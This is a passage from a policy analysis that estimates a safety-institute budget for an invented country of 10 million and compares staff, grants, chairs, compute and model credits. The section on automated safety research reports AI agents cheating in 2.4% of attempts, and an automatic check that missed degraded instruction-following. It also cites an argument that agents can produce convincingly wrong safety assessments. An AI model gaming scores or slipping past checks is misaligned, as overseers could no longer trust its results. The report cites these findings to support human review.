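Norway's figures can be used to estimate that spending for the invented country. Active Norwegian AI projects with national or EU funding had planned spending of NOK 1 billion for 2025, or 0.019% of Norway's GDP of about NOK 5.2 trillion. The same percentage of the invented country's €600 billion GDP is €115 million, and a third of that is about €38 million.

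Canadian figures give a much smaller sum. The three federal research councils gave academic AI projects over C$1 billion in ten years, or about C$100 million a year. That is around 0.003% of Canada's GDP. The same share of the invented country's GDP is €19 million, and a third of that is €6.4 million. The Canadian figure is too low because it leaves out CIFAR and the average includes years when there was less AI research. Still, the sixfold gap shows that the result depends heavily on which grants a ministry counts.

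The result depends even more on what counts as safety. Safety's estimated share of the funding for Norway's six AI centres was about 5% under the narrow definition and 37% under the broad one. If the invented country's research had the same mix, the country would already spend €43 million on safety under the broad definition, and could announce that it had met the one-third target without funding any new researchers. Under the narrow definition, it would already spend about €6 million and need €33 million more.

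The argument for one third also fits a mid-sized country less well than a frontier lab. At a lab, the other two thirds make models more powerful, so it makes sense to link safety spending to them. Public AI money in Norway mostly goes to subjects such as robotics, education and industrial decision-making. Under the formula, a larger grant for AI in schools would require more safety research, even though the grant doesn't make frontier models more dangerous. The formula would also give a safety budget of zero for a country that funded no AI research, although its people would face the same models.

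A reserved share works better as a rule for a research council than as a way to size an institute. Reserving even 5% of the council's AI money for safety research would stop general AI research from absorbing the whole budget, provided the council defined safety research narrowly and published a list of the projects that count.

### Costing a list of tasks

A government can instead write down what it wants to know and price the work:

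budget = sum over all tasks of (people × cost per person + compute + security)

This formula counts computing and security separately, so its cost per person should be lower than the British average. The example uses €200,000, a little above the €181,000 that a Bundestag committee estimated for each new post at a German regulator. Renting two machines with eight processors each, enough to run the largest open-weight models, costs about €360,000 a year at $3 per processor-hour. The staff numbers and the €1 million for a secure room and monitoring equipment are illustrative.

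| Task | People | Compute and security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read foreign findings and advise ministers | 5 | – | €1.0 million |
| Test new models for hacking, weapons and agent risks | 8 | €0.7 million | €2.3 million |
| Test models in the national language and in public services | 4 | €0.1 million | €0.9 million |
| Attack a copy of the power or water network | 6 | €0.4 million | €1.6 million |
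| Collect and study incidents | 3 | – | €0.6 million |
| Monitor tests and run the secure room | 3 | €1.0 million | €1.6 million |
| Research on alignment | 12 | €0.7 million | €3.1 million |
| Management, hiring and legal work | 5 | – | €1.0 million |
| Total | 46 | €2.9 million | €12.1 million |

The average is €263,000 per person, somewhat below the British average. This comparison is a useful check, because an average of €100,000 or €1 million would suggest that the list had left something out or counted something twice.

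The total is only as reliable as the list of tasks. Officials who want a bigger institute can always propose another task, and a finance ministry can always call one unnecessary. If ministers removed the language tests, the copied network, the incident work and the alignment research, the cost would drop to €5.9 million, which equals the median peer budget only by coincidence. At €250,000 per person, the full list would cost €14.4 million.

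At least they would be arguing about something concrete. A minister who cuts €1.6 million from this budget can see that nobody will test attacks on the power network. If the budget were set by matching peer countries, the minister would see only that the same cut brings spending closer to Canada's. The list also shows which jobs another body already does. If the national cybersecurity agency has a copy of the power network, the institute can borrow it and save most of the cost.

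### Hiring as many researchers as will come

The fourth method starts from the labour market:

budget = (qualified researchers who would accept ÷ technical share of staff) × cost per employee

Britain's institute went from one AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 100 technical staff in January 2026. With a seventh of Britain's population, the invented country might hire 14 in the same time. It has no frontier lab in its capital, so we assume it hires half as many, or seven. About 90 of the British institute's 200 staff were specialists (45%), so an institute with seven researchers would have about 16 staff in total. At €300,000 per staff member, the budget would be €4.8 million.

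The number of people the institute can hire depends on what ministers decide to pay. Suppose that an extra €100,000 a year for each technical post doubled the number who accept, from seven to 14. The institute would then have 31 people and cost €10.7 million, made up of €9.3 million at the original pay and €1.4 million for the increase. Half of the €1.4 million would go to the seven who would have come anyway, because an institute can't easily pay newcomers more than colleagues who do the same job.

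Few people work on AI safety worldwide. The latest public count, from September 2025, estimated about 620 full-time equivalents in technical work at 68 active organisations, and about 500 more in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical total had been growing by 21% a year and would be close to 790 by December 2026 if that rate continued.

Plans and proposals in four countries add up to about 720 posts. Japan's prime minister wants the country's institute to have 170 more people than it had in March 2026, and Britain was aiming for 100 more. At the British cost per employee, Bitkom's proposed budget for Germany would pay for about 250 staff, and Kate Chaney's proposed A$100 million for Australia would pay for about 200. If the share of technical staff matched Britain's, about 320 of the 720 would be technical, equal to two-fifths of everyone in the estimated pool. Governments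 have not funded most of these posts, and they could not fill them all at once by recruiting from each other.

The count is too low, perhaps by half. It covers only organisations that specialise in safety or have known safety teams, so it misses many university researchers and most Chinese groups. It lists 50 technical staff at the British institute, which reports over 100, and only 15 at OpenAI. It also lists ten technical researchers at one university centre, where a staff member estimated there were about 18. If the real pool is twice the count, the 320 posts would still be a fifth of it.

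Organisers of safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026, far more than the counted workforce. The shortage is mainly of experienced people who can choose a research question and supervise beginners. If a new institute met its staffing target by hiring seven recent fellows and nobody senior, it might be unable to tell whether a test had worked.

*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looks for researchers in IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people, and tests candidates in a work trial lasting several days, which is a better guide to skill than a job title. Consultants could plausibly build test environments or monitoring systems for an institute that already has a good technical director. Hiring them would also let the institute expand for a short project without making permanent appointments, although they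 may take what they have learned with them when the contract ends.

### The smallest useful team

Research itself has no obvious minimum size. The 68 technical organisations in the worldwide count averaged nine people, and Apollo Research, whose tests frontier labs have used, had about 19. These groups can specialise in one problem, whereas a national institute has to answer ministers' questions on subjects as different as hacking and biological weapons.

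That duty implies a rough minimum staff. An institute that covers hacking, weapons and AI agents needs at least two people on each, six in all, so that one resignation doesn't end the work. It also needs two engineers to run the test machines and watch for accidents, two advisers who can explain results to ministers, a director and an administrator. The total is 12 people, or €3.6 million a year at the British average of €300,000 per person.

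Four experts worked on the British anthrax test alone, so a team of 12 could run perhaps one demanding test at a time and would have to rely on foreign results for everything else. A government that wants only to read and question those results could manage with about five people.

In a small economy, matching a peer's rate of spending may not pay for this minimum. A country would need a GDP of €1.1 trillion to afford 12 people at Canada's rate, but only €163 billion at Britain's. A country below the minimum would do better to cover one danger well, or share a team with a neighbour, than to appoint one person for each danger.

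### A total for the invented country

| Method | Main result | Other results | Staff in the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer's share of GDP | €5.9 million | €1.9 million (Canada) to €13.3 million (Britain) | 20 |
| One third of public AI research | €38 million | €6.4 million (Canadian research spending) | 128, if it all went to an institute |
| Task list | €12.1 million | €5.9 million (shorter list) to €14.4 million (higher staff costs) | 46 |
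| Available researchers | €4.8 million | €10.7 million (higher pay) | 16 |

The results differ because the methods measure different things. The median peer budget includes several institutes that are new or mostly give advice. The one-third rule is tied to all public AI research, most of which has nothing to do with frontier models. The task list includes work that the country couldn't staff in its first few years. The hiring estimate covers how many people would come, but not what they should do.

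About €12 million a year is a reasonable goal for this country, because it is the only total that comes with a description of the work. It is also close to the €13.3 million needed to match Britain, which would reassure a finance minister that the task list isn't extravagant. Based on the hiring estimate, the country could start at about €5 million and add money as qualified people join, much as Bitkom proposed for Germany.

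Of the 46 people on the list, the 12 alignment researchers could already be working at universities, so the institute would have to hire 34. At the slower pace, that would take about five and a half years. If higher pay doubled the number of people who accept, it would take less than three years and add about €1.5 million a year in salaries. The doubling is a guess, but the government could test it cheaply by advertising the first few technical posts at the higher rate and seeing who applies.

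## How to divide the total among staff, grants, chairs, compute and joint funds

If a staff member at a national institute costs €200,000 a year and a professor with a small team costs €500,000, an annual budget of €12 million would pay for 60 institute staff or 24 professors with teams. The institute staff could brief ministers next year but would train hardly any students, while the professors would train dozens, most of whom would graduate in the 2030s. The table compares five uses of the money, using judgements based mainly on what happened in Britain, Canada, Norway and Singapore.

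| Use | Time to first result | Years committed | Ease of stopping | Advice to government | Students trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | 6–12 months after the first senior hire | Permanent, or contracts of 3–5 years | Hard | Within days | Few |
| Research grants | 1–2 years from the call | 1–5 | Easy, when each grant ends | Little, unless the terms require it | Some, if the grant lasts four years |
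| Chairs | 2–3 years for a new professor, months for an established one | 5, or until retirement | Very hard | Depends on the professor | Most |
| Compute and AI models | Days if rented, about two years if built | None if rented, about 5 if bought | Easy if rented | None without staff | None without supervisors |
| Joint funds | 6–12 months to the awards, then 1–2 years | Usually one round | Easy between rounds | Little | Some |

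A government that needs answers within a year has to spend mostly on staff and rented compute. One that wants experienced researchers in ten years has to start paying for doctorates now, even though it can't know what those researchers will work on.

Chairs are the riskiest commitment because AI may change research before the term ends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. A five-year chair awarded in 2027 would run until 2032. The professor's job will look very different after one year if Todd is right, but a country that funded no chairs will be short of supervisors if he is wrong. It therefore makes sense to fund a few chairs and review them, but not to put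 half the budget into them.

### What each use needs from the others

In-house staff make the other four uses of the money more valuable. They can tell a research council which risks to name in a call for proposals, question a grant holder's results and explain foreign findings to a minister. Without them, a government pays for papers that nobody in the ministry reads. Canada faces this problem with its Alignment Project grants, whose final reports go to British officials.

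Hiring staff also depends on the rest of the budget. Australia's institute has no grant fund, so it does little to expand its future hiring pool. Chairs and doctoral grants help train recruits, but only if public jobs exist when the students graduate. Otherwise a country trains people for frontier labs, as happened with David Duvenaud's former students in Toronto.

Compute produces no research without researchers, and a rented machine costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. Contributing to a joint fund can produce research even if a country has no experts of its own, but another government chooses the priorities and can decide not to open another funding round.

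The order of spending matters as well as the shares. A government should hire a technical director and a couple of advisers before it writes a call for grants, and rent compute when the first testers arrive. It can create chairs once someone in the institute can judge the candidates' work on safety.

### The acceleration METR measured

AI agents now do part of the work that a research budget used to pay people for. The most detailed outside evidence on how much this speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

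METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the public evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. Since October 2025, the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

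Outsiders can't check the main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also studied one company's benchmark scores, not safety research or the work of a public institute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need processors to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more. Part of the speed-up then comes from the extra processors. Tadepalli uses this model of software progress:

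progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes AI agents as well as people. If agents double the labour but compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. It doubles only if compute doubles too. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

The formula also implies that, at fixed prices, a lab makes the most progress by spending 55% of its money on labour and 45% on research compute. A public institute shouldn't copy that split, since much of its work is advising ministers, studying incidents and judging other people's tests, which need little compute. Its experimental teams still need both, because giving ten researchers better agents helps much less if they all have to queue for one machine.

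METR's result matters to a small country mainly because faster progress makes test results go out of date sooner. If models improve twice as fast, a result that would have stayed current for a year does so for about six months. The same testers then have to repeat their work twice as often or hand more of it to agents. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

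### How well agents do safety research

AI agents do very well at safety problems whose results a computer can score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models in seven days. The agents recovered 97% after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

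*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a later experiment on ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Every agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with the others. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

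The experimenters also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled. The agents had an advantage, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

Even so, five agents working for 48 hours cost only $960, at $4 an hour each for model use. If each of 150 attempts uses a processor for half an hour at $3 an hour, training adds $225. The total, about $1,200 before scoring, would pay one human researcher for about eight hours at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Anthropic has published the software, so a university in Oslo or Seoul could run it on open-weight models.

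A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score. All ten winning methods also made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 for five of the faults. The automatic check passed them because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A careful reader would notice that all ten models got worse, but a ministry that looked only at the pass marks would miss it.

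Much safety research has no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the British AI Security Institute, argues that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training pushes agents away from the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are ones people tend to miss. Agents built on the same model may also share its errors, which makes agreement between them weak evidence. Chen and colleagues used Claude models as researchers, monitors and judges. A public institute could reduce this risk by having a different developer's model, and then a person, check the work.

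Checking also takes time. Reading 1,601 proposals at half an hour each would take 800 hours, about half a person's working year. Agents can therefore increase the need for experienced researchers while reducing the need for people to run routine experiments.

### The price of a researcher's models

Public figures on model use vary widely. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, reports that OpenAI's researchers use around $600 of tokens a day and that some use more than $7,000. The top 1% of firms in data from Ramp, a payments company, spend $7,500 per employee per month, while the median firm spends $11.38, according to *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026).

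The table assumes 220 working days a year and $1.18 to the euro. The last column shows how much more a person on €200,000 has to produce for the models to be a better use of the money than more staff.

| Pattern of use | Cost per person a year | Extra output needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents for ten hours a day, at $4 an hour each | €37,000 | 19% |
| The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data | €76,000 | 38% |
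| OpenAI researchers, at $600 a day | €112,000 | 56% |
| OpenAI's heaviest users, at $7,000 a day | €1.3 million | 650% |

*When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that the top 1% of companies spend $89,000 per engineer a year. This is almost certainly the Ramp figure in the second row multiplied by twelve, so it shouldn't be counted as independent support. Tunguz also estimates that Anthropic spends 2.3 times its payroll on compute, but that includes training frontier models, so the ratio is no guide for a ministry.

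About €40,000 a year for each technical person is a reasonable starting point, which pays for slightly more than the five agents in the first row and breaks even if output rises by 20%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that under several economic models, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. But the gain could be far smaller and still exceed 20%.

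The cost of model use could rise quickly. In *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*, Hale (2026) reports a forecast that AI coding costs will pass developers' salaries by 2028. If model use cost as much as the post itself, a fixed budget would support 40% fewer technical staff than it would with model use at €40,000 per person.

### Whether to keep counting heads

Headcount is becoming a poor measure of capacity. An institute with 20 testers and good AI agents may well do more than one with 30 testers and no agents, but a minister who has promised 30 testers will be tempted to cut the model budget to pay for the other ten.

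An institute that uses AI agents still needs a minimum team, because ministers will want to question a person who understands the results. A staffing figure therefore works better as a minimum than as a target. Beyond that minimum, the institute could commit to a service, such as testing any important new open-weight model for hacking ability within two weeks, and let the director decide how to divide the work between staff and agents.

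The promise should include human review. Otherwise the cheapest way to meet it would be to publish whatever the agents produce.

### Credits from the companies under test

AI companies often offer evaluators free model use. If 39 technical staff at a public institute each use €40,000 worth of model access a year, free credits would save €1.56 million a year, enough to fund nearly eight more posts. But if the ministry spent the savings on new posts and the companies then ended the credits, the institute would have to cut those posts or stop using the models.

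METR, an evaluator, has only partly limited this dependence. It accepts access and tokens from several AI companies. It took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and it kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Even so, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

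Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three measures, one of which is compute allocation. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. A mid-sized country could offer to send staff, though Anthropic would choose whom to admit. METR's eleven weeks took little more than half a person-year, so even a small institute could spare the staff time.

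A few rules would let a government accept credits without relying on them:

- Pay cash for every test of the donor's own models, and for anything the institute must do in an emergency.
- Limit credits to a third of model use, and keep enough cash in reserve to replace them for six months.
- Make sure the main tools also run on another company's model and on an open-weight one.
- Publish the value, the end date and any right the donor has to review or redact results.
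- Keep donors out of decisions about which projects to fund.

With a limit of one third, the institute in the example would receive €520,000 in credits and need a reserve of €260,000. The same rules would work for larger gifts, such as the credits promised to Britain's biosecurity initiative, although no small country could keep a reserve that large. Cash grants from companies are easier to handle because a research council can put them in a common fund, and the projects survive if the company doesn't give again.

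### Three budgets for a country of 10 million

This example uses the invented country whose task list came to about €12 million a year. The smallest of the three budgets, €3 million, is close to what Norway has proposed for safety and model evaluation in 2027. The largest, €40 million, is about what a third of public AI research money might come to.

The annual prices used here are assumptions, because pay differs too much between countries to set standard ones. An in-house post costs €200,000 and a postdoc €120,000. A chair costs €500,000, which covers the professor, one postdoc and three doctoral students at €60,000 each. Access to AI models costs €40,000 for each technical person, including students, and renting a machine with eight processors costs €180,000.

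| Use | €3 million | €12 million | €40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | 10 posts, €2.0 million | 34 posts, €6.8 million | 60 posts, €15.5 million |
| Grants and research contracts | 3 posts, €0.36 million | 8 posts, €0.96 million | 60 posts, €8.8 million |
| Chairs | None | 2 chairs with 10 posts, €1.0 million | 6 chairs with 30 posts, €3.0 million |
| Models, processors and security | €0.54 million | €2.92 million | €10.6 million |
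| Joint funds and tests | €0.1 million | €0.32 million | €2.1 million |
| Total posts | 13 | 52 | 150 |

With a budget of €3 million, the institute employs four testers, two engineers, two advisers, a director and an administrator. It covers hacking and AI agents but not weapons, because weapons tests need a secure room and specialists, and a British result on anthrax is just as valid in other countries. One rented machine and the models cost €540,000. The joint funds pay for translators and annotators in international tests. The budget includes no chairs because one would take a sixth of it. If the ministry cuts 10%, the three postdoc grants should go first, because they end soon anyway and losing one of the two hacking testers would do more damage.

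With €12 million, the country can employ all 34 institute staff on the task list. The list uses the institute's rate for its 12 alignment researchers, but about the same money pays for 18 people if most are students and postdocs. Models cost €1.56 million, the secure room and monitoring €1 million, and two machines €360,000. Two machines should be enough for work like the ten-fault experiment, in which the agents needed 1,601 training runs. At half an hour per run, the machines' 16 processors could do about 280,000 runs a year if they did nothing else. A group that trains larger models should apply for time on a national supercomputer.

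The joint fund is the first thing to cut from this budget. It pays for three projects of the size Canada supported, and domestic researchers may be able to apply even if the country doesn't contribute. If that doesn't save enough, the ministry could ask the national cybersecurity agency to take over the tests on a copy of the power network. That would save €1.44 million, the cost of six posts and their models.

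The country couldn't hire enough people to triple the institute, so most of the additional money in the €40 million budget goes outside it, to 40 postdocs and to 20 engineers on a research contract for AI security. The budget also includes an extra €100,000 for each of the institute's 35 technical posts. Even if that doubled recruitment from seven specialists to 14 every two and a half years, filling the posts would take more than six years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated security work of the kind in the contract for budgets above $10 million over two to five years, and independent tests of dangerous capabilities for smaller budgets. The contract costs €4 million a year, so its total cost would pass $10 million in the third year. Twenty machines cost €3.6 million, the models €5 million and security €2 million.

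In this case, the council should cut postdoc grants first. Forty postdocs need perhaps 20 supervisors who understand the subject, and a country this size may not have them. Halving the number of postdocs would save €3.2 million, including spending on models, and the council could do this by making fewer new awards.

### When money should move

All three budgets are for a normal year, after several years of hiring. Until then, managers will have unspent salary money and will be strongly tempted to commit it to something permanent. Agreeing on review points before the institute opens would make that harder.

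| When | What to check | What to do with the money |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Whether agents raise output by more than they cost | Move money between posts and models |
| After one year | Whether half of the planned technical hires have arrived | If not, raise the pay on offer, then fund one-year grants |
| When a joint round is six months late | Whether the organiser has set a new date | If not, spend the share through the national research council |
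| After two years | Which government decisions the findings changed | If none, replace the next tester who leaves with an adviser |
| In a chair's fourth year | Whether the professor still works on safety and where the graduates went | Renew, or return the money to grants |
| When a developer offers early access | What security it requires | Pay for the secure room before any new grants |

The six-monthly check needs a small experiment. The institute could give similar test tasks to two teams, only one of them with agents. A reviewer who doesn't know which team did the work could then look for errors. The comparison has to include the cost of the time spent checking. If the team with agents produces 50% more sound results, the director could leave the next vacancy empty and double the model budget for five colleagues. If it produces only 10% more, the institute is paying too much for its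 models.

One such trial will be noisy, so the director should move one post at a time. Dismissing a tester because agents did well in spring would be hard to reverse by autumn. By then, a new model might have made the old tests useless, and someone would have to design new ones.
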